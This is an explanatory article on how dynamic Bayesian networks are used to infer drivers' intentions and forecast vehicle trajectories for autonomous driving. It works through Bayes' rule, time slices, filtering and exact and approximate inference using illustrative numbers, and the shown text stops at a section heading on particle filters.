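# Dynamic Bayesian networks for predicting the manoeuvres and trajectories of road users in autonomous driving

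## What must an autonomous vehicle predict about other road users?

A dynamic Bayesian network is a probabilistic model of a situation that changes over time. It contains variables, only some of which sensors can measure. Probabilities link these variables to one another and to their own values a moment earlier. In autonomous driving, researchers use such networks to estimate what nearby road users (drivers with their vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians) are about to do and where they will be in a few seconds. The vehicle that makes the forecast is called the ego vehicle, and the vehicle whose behaviour it forecasts is called the target vehicle. The ego vehicle's planning software uses the forecasts to discard paths that could end in a collision.

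Suppose an autonomous vehicle is approaching a junction and the car ahead slows down. Its driver may be about to turn right, in which case the lane will soon be clear. Or the driver may be going straight on and braking only because the next car has braked, in which case the car ahead may stop.

The ego vehicle must base its predictions on the target vehicle's measured state, which consists of its position, speed and acceleration, with some sensor error. A manoeuvre is a named unit of driving, such as turning right or keeping lane. The intention is the manoeuvre or route the driver means to carry out, and no sensor measures it. The trajectory is the series of positions the target vehicle will pass through. One intention allows many trajectories, since a driver can take the same right turn briskly or stop halfway for a pedestrian.

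Researchers can't observe intentions, so they have to label their data using something they can observe. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) label a driver as intending a left lane change at a given moment if one follows within a fixed time, which they vary from one to six seconds. This definition is practical, but a driver who wanted to change lanes and gave up counts as having meant to stay.

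The turn indicator is an imperfect guide to whether a driver will turn. Liebner, Klanner and colleagues (2013), in *Velocity-based Driver Intent Inference at Urban Intersections*, cite a survey by a German motoring club in which drivers signalled only 80% of their turns. Some drivers also signal and then go straight on, and radar and lidar cannot detect the lamp. Speed is the obvious alternative, and Liebner and colleagues tested it on 165 right turns and 80 straight crossings at one city junction. In one of their examples, a driver going straight on follows a car that is slowing to turn right. While the leading car is in the way, the predicted speed is much the same for every intention they consider, so the probabilities of those intentions separate only after that car has turned off.

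Klingelschmitt, Platho and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Behavior and Situation Information for Reliably Estimating Multiple Intentions*, had the same difficulty. In their recordings, the speeds of drivers about to turn right overlapped with those of drivers going straight on or stopping at a red light when the car was 15 to 20 metres from the stop line. Their system identified the correct intention in 34 of 37 approaches, but in only two of the four where the driver was following another car, which is a very small sample. It mistook the other two for right turns. Speed does not yet reveal the driver's intention at this point in the approach, and poor sensors are not the explanation, because both groups took their measurements from instruments on board the car under study.

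### Why a single best guess is not enough

When the same past can lead to several futures, a forecast of only one discards information about the others. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, therefore ask that a predictor return a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each. For example, an ego vehicle that estimates a 60% chance that another road user will turn right can keep its distance until the manoeuvre is clear, but it would have no reason to do so if the forecast were only "right turn".

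A crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 shows how an overconfident prediction can lead to a collision. A car was edging out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi run by Zoox. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped to give way. The robotaxi braked hard but hit it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could arise above 40 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox updated the software on all 270 vehicles. The report names no prediction method, so the crash is not evidence for or against any particular one.

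Sometimes even the type of road user is uncertain. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The system first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist.

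### Three classes of motion model

Any forecast of a vehicle's motion rests on an assumption about why vehicles move the way they do. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) sorted the methods then available by that assumption.

Physics-based models treat the target vehicle only as a moving body. The simplest assume constant speed or acceleration, and others assume a constant rate of turn. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared, a constant-speed forecast is wrong by 1 metre after one second and by 9 metres after three. A constant-deceleration forecast is more accurate at first, but it predicts that the car will stop after five seconds, whereas a driver who is turning right will ease off the brake at around 6 metres per second and continue round the corner. Lefèvre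 and colleagues put the useful range of these models at less than a second. This is a rule of thumb, and assuming constant speed works for longer on an empty motorway. The models fail when the driver begins a new manoeuvre or reacts to something outside the car.

Manoeuvre-based models predict a vehicle's motion from what its driver is trying to do. One approach compares the vehicle's path so far with typical paths recorded earlier at the same place, which works only at junctions with a similar layout. Another estimates the driver's intention from clues such as speed, road geometry and the indicator, then generates motion to match. Both approaches forecast further ahead, provided they identify the manoeuvre correctly. Their weakness is that they assume each vehicle manoeuvres independently of the others. In the junction scene, the model therefore cannot attribute the braking to the car in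 front and is likely to infer a right turn instead.

Interaction-aware models drop the assumption of independence, so that the behaviour of one road user depends on that of others. In 2014 there were few such models, and most were dynamic Bayesian networks. They can be slow to compute because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten road users to 190 for twenty. Lefèvre and colleagues judged that computing all the possible trajectories took too long for real-time risk assessment. However, computing time depends heavily on how many interactions a model includes. Liebner and colleagues modelled only the effect of the leading car on the car behind it, and the faster version of their method ran in under a millisecond.

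The three classes are still useful for identifying what a predictor leaves out. More recent surveys, including one by Abdel Madjid and colleagues, tend to group methods by technique instead and give much of their space to neural predictors.

### From evidence to intention: Bayes' rule

The conditional probability P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is the share of the cases with B in which A also holds:

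P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

What the ego vehicle wants is P(intention | observation). What engineers can more easily estimate from recordings is the reverse, P(observation | intention): how often drivers who turn right slow down at this point. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(intention | observation) = P(observation | intention) × P(intention) / P(observation)

P(intention) is the prior, the probability before the observation, and the result is the posterior. The denominator is the total probability of the observation, summed over all intentions that could have produced it.

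Some invented numbers show the rule at work on the junction scene. Let 30% of drivers turn right here and the rest go straight on. With a clear road ahead, 90% of those turning slow down at this point, as do 20% of the others. The probability that a slowing driver will turn is then

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

If a car in front is braking, almost everybody slows, say 95% of those turning and 90% of the others. The posterior probability of a turn is then 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31, barely above the prior of 0.30, so the ego vehicle gains almost no information from the observation.

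Liebner and colleagues applied the same rule to 36 hypotheses, each combining one of four intentions, one of three speed profiles and one of three rates of acceleration. In one version of the method, they simulated each hypothesis over the past second, scored it by how closely it matched the measured distance and speed, and summed the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses for each intention.

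### A static network with three variables

With more than a few variables, writing down a probability for every combination becomes hopeless: ten yes-or-no variables already have 1,024 combinations. A Bayesian network cuts the work down. It is a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a variable and an arrow runs to it from each variable on which it directly depends, its parents. The probability of any complete combination is a product with one factor per variable:

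P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

If none of the ten variables has more than three parents, 80 numbers at most are enough.

A lane change on a motorway makes a small example. Whether there is a free gap in the next lane affects whether the driver changes lane, and the manoeuvre affects whether the car moves towards the lane line:

free gap → manoeuvre → movement towards the line

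Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Variable | Parent's value | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free gap in the next lane | (no parent) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Manoeuvre is a lane change | gap free | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Manoeuvre is a lane change | no gap | 0.01 | 0.99 |
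| Movement towards the line | changing lane | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Movement towards the line | keeping lane | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The last row allows for drivers who wander within their lane. Suppose the ego vehicle sees a free gap and sees the target vehicle moving towards the line. Two combinations fit:

- free gap, lane change, movement: 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.048
- free gap, lane keeping, movement: 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.054

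The posterior probability of a lane change is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.054) ≈ 0.47. Without the gap, the same movement gives 0.0032 / (0.0032 + 0.0396) ≈ 0.07, and the most likely explanation is that the driver is drifting within the lane. If another vehicle hides the gap from view, the ego vehicle can still calculate the probability by adding up both cases, which gives 0.0512 / 0.1448 ≈ 0.35.

No arrow runs directly from the gap to the movement, so in the model the gap has no further effect on how the car moves once the manoeuvre is known. This is a simplification, since a driver squeezing into a tight gap may well swerve faster than one with plenty of room.

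Published networks have used this cause, intention and symptom pattern for real traffic. *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) applies it to drivers facing a yellow light. The causes include how long the light has been yellow and the time left to reach the junction, the intention is to stop or to pass, and the symptoms are speed and acceleration. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network for inferring whether a driver will yield. It divides the range of each continuous measurement into intervals so that a table can hold it. As a result, two nearly identical speeds can fall on either side of a boundary and count as different evidence.

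*Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, a 1995 conference paper, describes a network that estimates which manoeuvre a driver is making. Given only that a car is in the right-hand lane, the network gives a probability of 0.64 that the driver is shifting one lane to the right and 0.35 that the driver is overtaking.

### No memory of the previous moment

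The three-variable network estimates the probability of a lane change at each moment without using earlier observations. Suppose the gap stays free while the sensors report movement towards the line, then no movement, then movement again, all within a fraction of a second. The probability goes from 0.47 to 0.02 and back to 0.47, although no driver changes plan that fast. It also stays at 0.47 after ten reports of movement in a row, although a steady drift towards the line should be stronger evidence of a lane change than a single brief movement.

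Multiplying the reports together as though they were independent evidence leads to the opposite error, overconfidence, because consecutive frames largely repeat one another. Three reports of movement would push the probability to 0.98, and a sensor running at 25 frames per second delivers three in about a tenth of a second. Liebner and colleagues raised this objection, and the faster version of their method averages the scores over a short window instead.

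A dynamic Bayesian network addresses this problem by repeating the variables in successive time slices and making each manoeuvre depend on the previous one. Kılınç and colleagues used drone recordings of motorway traffic to test the effect of this kind of memory. They took a classifier that treats each frame separately and added a filter that carries the previous estimate forward. Even with unlimited memory, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, while the predicted intention flipped far less often. With 0.2 seconds of memory, the system was much more likely to predict the correct lane change a second in advance and maintain that prediction.

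The difference was largest when the sensors failed. With no observations, the three-variable network returns its prior, a 6% chance of a lane change, even if the manoeuvre looked obvious a moment earlier. In tests with complete sensor blackouts, Kılınç and colleagues found that lengthening the memory to 3.2 seconds raised the average success rate across lane keeping, left changes and right changes (balanced accuracy) from about 65% to about 85%.

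## How does a dynamic Bayesian network represent time?

A dynamic Bayesian network represents the continuous motion of road users as a series of snapshots, called time slices, at equal intervals. With slices 0.1 seconds apart, the network runs at 10 hertz (Hz), and slice 37 represents the situation 3.7 seconds after the start. The network has no variables for the moments between slices. As *Expectation Propagation for Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2012) points out, evidence can enter such a model, and questions can be asked about it, only at the slice times. A radar reading that arrives 0.03 seconds after one slice must therefore be assigned to that slice or the next.

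The same quantities recur in every slice. A template variable is one of these quantities without a time attached, such as "manoeuvre". Attaching a time turns it into an ordinary variable, such as the manoeuvre in slice 37, with its own value and probability. The time template consists of the template variables and the dependencies between them, both within a slice and from one slice to the next. For example, *Prototyping Smart Assistance with Bayesian Autonomous Driver Models* describes a template that spans two slices and has variables for a driver's perceptions, goals and actions, of which only the goals are hidden.

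### Two small networks define the whole model

Murphy (2002), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, defines the model by a pair of networks. The initial network is an ordinary Bayesian network for the first time slice. The transition network covers two neighbouring slices and gives each variable in the later slice a probability distribution conditional on its parents, which can lie in the same slice or the one before. Edges between slices point forward in time, and edges within a slice can point in any direction that creates no cycle.

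The lane-change network from the previous section needs only two extra edges to become dynamic:

- within a slice: free gap → manoeuvre → movement towards the line
- between slices: free gap → free gap, and manoeuvre → manoeuvre

The earlier table serves as the initial network. The transition network needs new numbers, again invented, for slices 0.1 seconds apart.

| Variable in slice t | Parents' values | Yes | No |
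|---|---|---|---|
| Free gap | gap free in slice t−1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Free gap | no gap in slice t−1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Manoeuvre is a lane change | changing lane in slice t−1, gap or no gap | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Manoeuvre is a lane change | keeping lane in slice t−1, gap free in slice t | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Manoeuvre is a lane change | keeping lane in slice t−1, no gap in slice t | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Movement towards the line | changing lane in slice t | 0.80 | 0.20 |
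| Movement towards the line | keeping lane in slice t | 0.10 | 0.90 |

To cover a longer period, the software lays down the initial network once and then copies the transition network as often as necessary. This is called unrolling. If Xₜ stands for all the variables in slice t, the probability of a complete history from slice 0 to slice T is

P(X₀) × P(X₁ | X₀) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … = P(X₀) × ∏ P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

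Each factor P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁) splits again into one factor per variable. With G for the gap, M for the manoeuvre and L for movement towards the line, it becomes

P(Gₜ | Gₜ₋₁) × P(Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁, Gₜ) × P(Lₜ | Mₜ)

The conditions Gₜ₋₁ and Mₜ₋₁ in this formula come from edges between slices, and the other two, Gₜ and Mₜ, come from edges within the slice.

Suppose the gap is free in slices 0 and 1, and the sensors report no movement towards the line at first and then movement. The history in which the driver keeps lane throughout has probability

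0.60 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.10 ≈ 0.047

and the history in which the driver begins a lane change in slice 1 has probability

0.60 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.80 ≈ 0.004

The driver may also have been changing lane in slice 0. Including those histories in the sum gives a probability of 0.21 for a lane change in slice 1, compared with 0.47 in the static network. Filtering, the subject of the next section, computes this sum efficiently as each new slice arrives.

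Ten seconds of driving at 10 Hz unrolls into 100 slices and 300 variables, but the model still needs only 11 separate numbers because every copy uses the same tables. The network also does not have to keep growing for as long as the car drives. *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Talluri, Madsen and Weidl, 2025) uses 15 slices at 10 Hz, about a second and a half, to detect vehicles cutting in ahead of the ego vehicle.

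### What the template assumes

The factorisation relies on the Markov assumption that, once the previous slice is known, earlier slices add no information about the current one. For example, two drivers may each be 20 metres behind a lorry and travelling at its speed. One has just caught up, while the other has been stuck there for two minutes and is probably keener to overtake. If the slice holds only distance, speed and manoeuvre, the model has to give both drivers the same chance of pulling out.

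Adding the missing history to the slice as another variable, here the time spent behind the lorry, solves this problem. When a state depends on the last two slices, Murphy's general method is to define a larger state that contains both. The drawback is that a variable with three values becomes one with nine.

Many networks also assume that measurements depend only on the hidden variables of their own slice. A misaligned camera violates this assumption. If it wrongly reports movement towards the line in one slice, it will probably do so again in the next, whatever the driver is doing. Time slices alone therefore don't stop repetitive frames from making the network overconfident. In the template above, each report of movement still multiplies the odds of a lane change by eight (0.80 / 0.10). An edge from each measurement to the next can help. Murphy (2002), in a book chapter also called *Dynamic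 Bayesian Networks*, notes that models with such edges fit the data better but do not necessarily classify better.

The other main assumption is time invariance, which means that the same transition table applies at every step. (The word "dynamic" refers to the traffic; the network stays the same.) Motorway exits are a problem for this assumption because drivers 300 metres before an exit are more likely to move towards the exit lane than drivers halfway between two exits. Kılınç and colleagues use one fixed table of transition probabilities, so their model gives the same chance of starting a lane change in both places until the measurements begin to differ.

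Adding a variable also helps here. If distance to the exit is a parent of the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre's probability can change along the road while the conditional probability table stays fixed. For conditions that no sensor measures directly, such as a slippery surface, Murphy suggests a hidden variable that selects the set of probabilities to use.

### Hidden Markov models and Kalman filters

Two older, simpler models are dynamic Bayesian networks with a restricted template. One is the hidden Markov model, which has a single discrete hidden variable in each slice, and the measurements depend on that variable. Kılınç and colleagues built a lane-change filter of this kind. Its hidden variable has three values (lane keeping, left change and right change), each with a starting probability of one third, and a three-by-three table links one slice to the next.

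In a Kalman filter the hidden state consists of continuous quantities. Each new state is a weighted sum of the old values plus noise that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). For a car travelling along its lane at constant speed, with slices Δ seconds apart, the template is

positionₜ = positionₜ₋₁ + Δ × speedₜ₋₁ + noise

speedₜ = speedₜ₋₁

Even if the sensors measure only position, the filter can estimate the speed from how the position changes. This is the constant-speed model from the physics-based class, with uncertainty added.

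A Kalman filter's forecast is always a single bell curve, which is a serious limitation when the road user faces a choice. In Murphy's example, a bird or an aeroplane heading for an obstacle will swerve to one side or the other, but a single bell curve that averages the two puts the most probability on the obstacle itself. A more general dynamic Bayesian network can combine discrete and continuous variables, so that the manoeuvre determines the equation of motion and the forecast has a separate peak for each option. With two possible manoeuvres at every slice, however, there are already 1,024 possible histories after one second at 10 Hz, so software has to approximate.

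### One large state or several small variables

A hidden Markov model could in principle represent several cars if its one hidden variable had a value for every combination of their manoeuvres. Three cars on a motorway, each keeping lane, moving left or moving right, have 27 combinations, so the transition table needs 27 × 27 = 729 entries.

A dynamic Bayesian network can have one manoeuvre variable per car instead. If each car's manoeuvre depends only on its own previous manoeuvre, the network needs three tables of nine entries each, 27 in all. If the manoeuvres of the second and third cars also depend on the previous manoeuvre of the car ahead, their tables grow to 27 entries each and the total becomes 63.

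The large table can express everything the small ones can. Without interaction, each of its 729 entries is the product of three entries from the small tables. But an engineer who estimates the large table from recordings cannot easily enforce that pattern, and so needs much more data. Murphy also used separate variables for motorway traffic. Each location had one hidden variable, either free-flowing or congested, which depended on the previous states of that location and its immediate neighbours. For ten locations, a single table would have more than a million entries, while ten separate tables would have at most 160 in total.

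The savings in computing time are smaller. Hidden variables that are separate in the template become dependent on one another once they share evidence, and Murphy warns that for most dynamic Bayesian networks the computing time for an exact calculation still grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables.

### Choosing the slice length

The equipment often determines the length of a time slice. Kılınç and colleagues use slices of 0.04 seconds because their drone footage runs at 25 frames per second, and Talluri and colleagues use slices of 0.1 seconds because their simulator runs at 10 Hz. Otherwise, designers generally choose a length to suit whichever part of the system changes fastest, and the whole network then has to run at that rate, according to *Reasoning at the Right Time Granularity* (Saria, Nodelman and Koller, 2012). A driver can turn the wheel in a few tenths of a second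 but may follow the same route for half an hour. At 10 Hz, the network contains 600 copies of the route variable for each minute of driving, probably all with the same value.

Longer slices would reduce computation but lose detail. *Learning Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2012) notes that a single transition covers everything a variable does within a slice. If the slices are one second apart, a driver who drifts towards the line and back within that second may appear not to have moved.

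Slice length also affects which edges the template needs. Talluri and colleagues take a driver's reaction time to be 0.75 seconds. With slices 0.1 seconds apart, a driver responds to a braking car several slices after it brakes. With one-second slices, the braking and the response can fall in the same slice, so the template needs an edge between them within that slice. If two drivers respond to each other within one slice, the edges would have to run both ways and form a cycle, which a Bayesian network does not allow. Shorter slices avoid this because each driver's action can depend on what the other did a slice earlier.

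*Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (Nodelman, Shelton and Koller, 2013; first presented in 2002) does without slices by replacing the probability of a change per slice with a rate of change per unit of time. Given a table of rates Q, the transition probabilities for any interval are exp(Q × interval), where exp is the matrix exponential. The calculation can then go straight from one observation to the next, however irregular the timing, whereas a network with slices has to step through all the empty ones in between. The driving networks described here still use fixed slices, probably because vehicle sensors deliver data at a fairly steady rate.

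### How long a manoeuvre lasts

A transition probability can only be interpreted together with the slice length. If a manoeuvre continues into the next slice with probability p, it lasts 1 / (1 − p) slices on average. In the lane-change template p is 0.90, which gives an average of ten slices. At 10 Hz that is one second, too short for most lane changes. An average of ten seconds at that rate needs p = 0.99.

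| Average duration | p at 1 Hz | p at 10 Hz | p at 25 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 5 seconds | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| 10 seconds | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

Kılınç and colleagues use the same formula to simulate sensor faults. To make the data on a neighbouring vehicle go missing for an average of one second (25 frames) at a time, they give data missing in one frame a 0.96 probability of being missing in the next.

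Changing the slice length requires recalculating the transition probabilities. *Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hamlet and Crane, 2015) models a driver at a junction who may not have noticed the ego vehicle. At each 0.1-second step, a driver with a clear view has a 5% chance of observing it, which gives a chance of about 40% over the first second. Keeping the 5% but using 25 steps per second would raise this to 72%, making the simulated driver far more attentive only because the time steps are shorter.

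When the slice length doubles, the complete new table is the matrix of transition probabilities multiplied by itself. Squaring p gives a slightly low value because it leaves out drivers who stop changing lane and start again in between. In the lane-change template with a free gap, the probability that a driver who is changing lane now is also changing lane 0.2 seconds later is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.811, of which 0.001 comes from those drivers.

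Even when p gives the right average duration, the spread of durations is wrong. The probability that a manoeuvre lasts exactly d slices is (1 − p) × pᵈ⁻¹, the geometric distribution, so the most likely duration is always a single slice, however large p is. With p = 0.98 at 10 Hz, lane changes last five seconds on average, but 18% end within the first second and 13% go on for more than ten. In the model, a driver four seconds into the manoeuvre also has the same expected time remaining as one who has just begun. Continuous-time networks have the same defect, because a constant rate of change leads to exponential durations, the continuous counterpart of geometric ones.

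One remedy is to divide the manoeuvre into stages that the driver must pass through in order. With five stages averaging one second each, a lane change still takes five seconds on average, but now only 0.2% of lane changes end within the first second and about 2% last more than ten. The stages need not correspond to physical phases of the manoeuvre.

Murphy's chapter also describes a more flexible method that adds a duration variable to the template. When a manoeuvre begins, the model draws its length from a probability table, which can hold a distribution of any shape. The variable then counts down by one in each slice, and the manoeuvre can change only when the count reaches zero. With durations of up to ten seconds at 10 Hz, the counter needs about 100 values, so the hidden state has about 100 times as many possible values. A straightforward calculation would take about 10,000 times as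 long, but software that exploits the predictable countdown can reduce this to about 100 times.

Whether the extra complexity is worthwhile depends partly on what "intention" means in the model. Hamlet and Crane treat the other driver's intention as constant for the whole encounter, which is the same as setting p to 1. That may be reasonable for a few seconds at a junction, but it cannot represent a driver who changes their mind. Kılınç and colleagues label a lane change as intended from five seconds beforehand, so the labelled intention nearly always lasts five seconds, whereas their hidden Markov model assumes that durations follow a geometric distribution. They accept that their Markov assumptions hold only approximately.

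### Where the method came from

The early work behind dynamic Bayesian networks already dealt with how long things last. Dean and Kanazawa's *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning* (1988) used statistics to estimate how long a fact is likely to remain true without evidence to the contrary. Their report *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (1989) combined persistence with cause and effect in a single probabilistic network, and both Murphy and Nodelman et al. cite it as the source of dynamic Bayesian networks. Other histories credit Paul Dagum, who developed similar networks for forecasting at Stanford's medical informatics group in the early 1990s. Murphy's 2002 thesis gathered the many variants into one framework, and Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman's textbook *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2009) presents them as one kind of template model.

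Driving was an early application. Kanazawa also worked on *The BATmobile* (Forbes, Huang and colleagues, 1995), a project to build a "Bayesian automated taxi". Its networks, then called dynamic probabilistic networks, had to handle noisy or failed sensors and uncertainty about what other vehicles would do. The taxi drove only in simulation, where it handled various difficult traffic situations. In *Probabilistic Models of Driver Behavior*, Oza later built networks of individual drivers' behaviour so that the taxi could respond to a manoeuvre before it began. Later work on motorways includes Li and colleagues' two-slice lane-change network, one of several that Abdel Madjid and colleagues list in their survey.

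## How are the probabilities updated while the vehicle drives?

Whenever new sensor data arrive, the ego vehicle's software updates its belief, the current probability distribution over the variables that no sensor measures. Computing the belief from all the observations so far is called filtering. Filtering reuses the previous belief, which under the Markov assumption already contains everything that the older observations can contribute. The software therefore doesn't have to list every possible history of the manoeuvre and add up the probabilities, as in the two-slice example above. With two manoeuvres and ten seconds of driving at 10 Hz, there would be about 10³⁰ histories to list.

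### Predict, then update

Let Mₜ be the manoeuvre in slice t and yₜ the observation in that slice. The software starts from the belief for slice t−1. The predict step carries this belief forward by one slice without using the new observation:

P(Mₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = Σ P(Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁) × P(Mₜ₋₁ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all values of Mₜ₋₁, so it covers every way the driver could have arrived at manoeuvre Mₜ. Because of the Markov assumption, the first factor can leave out the older observations.

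The update step is Bayes' rule, with the predicted probability as the prior:

P(Mₜ | y₁, …, yₜ) = P(yₜ | Mₜ) × P(Mₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The denominator again sums the numerator over all values of Mₜ. This step uses the assumption that a measurement depends only on the hidden variables of its own slice.

This worked example uses only the manoeuvre and the drift towards the line, without the gap, and its numbers are again invented. At the start, the probability of a lane change is 0.05. A driver who is keeping lane begins a change in the next slice with probability 0.02, and a driver who is changing lane continues with probability 0.9. The sensors report drift in 60% of slices during a lane change and in 5% during lane keeping.

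The predict step for slice 1 gives

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064

If the sensors now report drift, the update step gives

(0.064 × 0.6) / (0.064 × 0.6 + 0.936 × 0.05) = 0.0384 / 0.0852 ≈ 0.45

The same two steps produce the remaining rows of the table.

| Slice | Observation | P(change) after predicting | P(change) after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drift | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 2 | drift | 0.42 | 0.90 |
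| 3 | no drift | 0.81 | 0.64 |

In slice 3, the filter's estimate falls only to 0.64, whereas a static network with a prior of 0.05 would give 0.02. This is partly because the filter carries over evidence from earlier slices, and partly because a report of no drift is fairly weak evidence, since 40% of the slices in a real lane change have no drift. Such a report multiplies the odds of a lane change by 0.42 (0.4 / 0.95). A report of drift multiplies them by 12, which is too much if consecutive reports share the same sensor error.

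### Filtering, prediction and smoothing

Prediction, in the technical sense, means computing probabilities for a slice later than the last observation. The software repeats the predict step and skips the update. The probability that the driver is changing lane falls from 0.90 in slice 2 to 0.81 one slice later and 0.37 ten slices later. It eventually settles at 0.17, the share of time that drivers in this model spend changing lane. The same thing happens when a sensor fails, because the filter then has no observations to update with.

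Smoothing revises the probabilities for an earlier slice using observations that came after it. In slice 1 the filter gave a lane change a probability of 0.45. After the second report of drift, the smoothed probability for slice 1 is 0.88, because a driver keeping lane would probably not have drifted again. To compute this, the software makes a second pass backwards through the slices and calculates how probable the later observations are for each value of the earlier manoeuvre.

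Smoothing over a whole recording improves estimates of the past, which are of little help to a vehicle that has to brake now, and Murphy describes it mainly as a step in training a model. An intermediate option is to report each estimate a few time slices late. At 10 Hz, a delay of three slices is 0.3 seconds, in which a car on a motorway travels about nine metres.

### Exact calculation in discrete networks

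With one hidden variable, the two steps need only a few multiplications. A network with several discrete hidden variables needs a systematic way to combine their tables, and the standard one is the junction tree. The lane-change template with the free gap (G), the manoeuvre (M) and the movement towards the line (L) shows how it works. The software first drops the direction of the arrows and joins any two parents that share a child, here Mₜ₋₁ and Gₜ. In larger networks it may have to add further edges, so that every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. It then collects the variables into groups whose members are all connected to one another, called cliques:

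(Gₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Gₜ) – (Mₜ₋₁, Gₜ, Mₜ) – (Mₜ, Lₜ)

Each clique has a table with one entry for each combination of its variables' values, and the software multiplies each conditional probability table into a clique that contains all of that table's variables. To pass information along the tree, it adds up the entries over the variables that the next clique lacks. It starts with the old belief about G and M in the first clique, sums out Gₜ₋₁, multiplies in the manoeuvre table and the evidence from L, and then sums out Mₜ₋₁, which leaves the new belief about G and M.

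L does not appear in the belief because no arrow runs from it to the next slice. Murphy proves that the variables with children in the next slice are enough to separate the past from the future, so the software can discard everything else. Here the belief has four entries, and the largest clique table has eight.

Updating becomes harder as the number of road users grows. If ten cars are in a queue and each driver reacts only to the car ahead, the template is sparse. Influence still passes back one car per time slice, so after nine slices the first car has influenced the last. The belief then has to be one joint table for all ten cars instead of a separate small table for each. With three possible manoeuvres per car, the joint table has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries, and for twenty cars it has about 3.5 billion.

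*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013; first presented in 1998) gives a small example network in which all the variables are dependent on one another by the third slice, or by the second if there is a shared observation. A junction tree still takes less computation than treating the ten cars as one variable, since its largest table has 3¹¹ entries (about 177,000) instead of the 3²⁰ in a full transition table. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of cars.

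Boyen and Koller's remedy was to approximate the belief after each slice by treating groups of variables as independent and keeping a small table for each group. They proved that the resulting errors stay bounded over time, because random transitions remove part of any difference between two beliefs. They measured this difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. By their theorem, each predict step in the two-manoeuvre example above cuts the divergence by at least 12%. On two practical networks, their method ran orders of magnitude faster than exact calculation with little loss of accuracy.

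However, the guarantee depends on the randomness. If a driver's intention never changes during an encounter, the 12% becomes zero and the theorem no longer limits the error. Murphy therefore calls deterministic transitions with uninformative observations the worst case for this method.

Exact calculation can also be easier when variables change once and then stay changed, as when a machine breaks down. Šingliar (2012) studied such variables in *Efficient inference in persistent Dynamic Bayesian Networks*. On the road, an example would be whether a driver has noticed the ego vehicle, assuming the driver does not forget it. In randomly generated tree-shaped networks of this kind, exact smoothing ran about 100 times faster than Boyen and Koller's approximation.

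### Why continuous motion rules out an exact answer

Positions and speeds are continuous, so a table can't list all their possible values. A Kalman filter instead represents their probabilities with a bell curve, which is completely described by a mean and a covariance (the spread of each quantity and the correlations between them). This works because a bell curve that passes through a linear equation with Gaussian noise is still a bell curve. A driving network violates the filter's assumptions in two ways.

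Each possible history of manoeuvres leads to its own bell curve, so with three possible manoeuvres, the exact belief after ten time slices is a weighted mixture of 59,049 bell curves.

The other is that vehicles turn. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and its heading is uncertain by about 30 degrees either way. After one second its possible positions lie on an arc, a shape that no bell curve has. The car is 10 metres ahead if it went straight, but 8.7 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side at either extreme. Rules such as "brake if the gap is under two metres" distort the distribution further, because they make the motion change abruptly at a threshold.

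The manoeuvres alone make the problem hard. Lerner and Parr (2013) proved in *Inference in Hybrid Networks*, a 2001 conference paper, that finding the probability of a discrete variable is NP-hard even if all the motion equations are linear and the network has a very simple structure. A method that solved every case in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and no such method is known. Unless P = NP, even an approximate method that runs in polynomial time can't keep its error below 0.5 in every case, and always answering 0.5 would already keep the error to at most 0.5.

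These are worst cases, and Lerner and Parr expected that in many applications a few of the bell curves would have most of the probability. Much practical software relies on this and drops curves with low weight or merges similar ones, so that the mixture stays the same size from one time slice to the next.

### The particle filter

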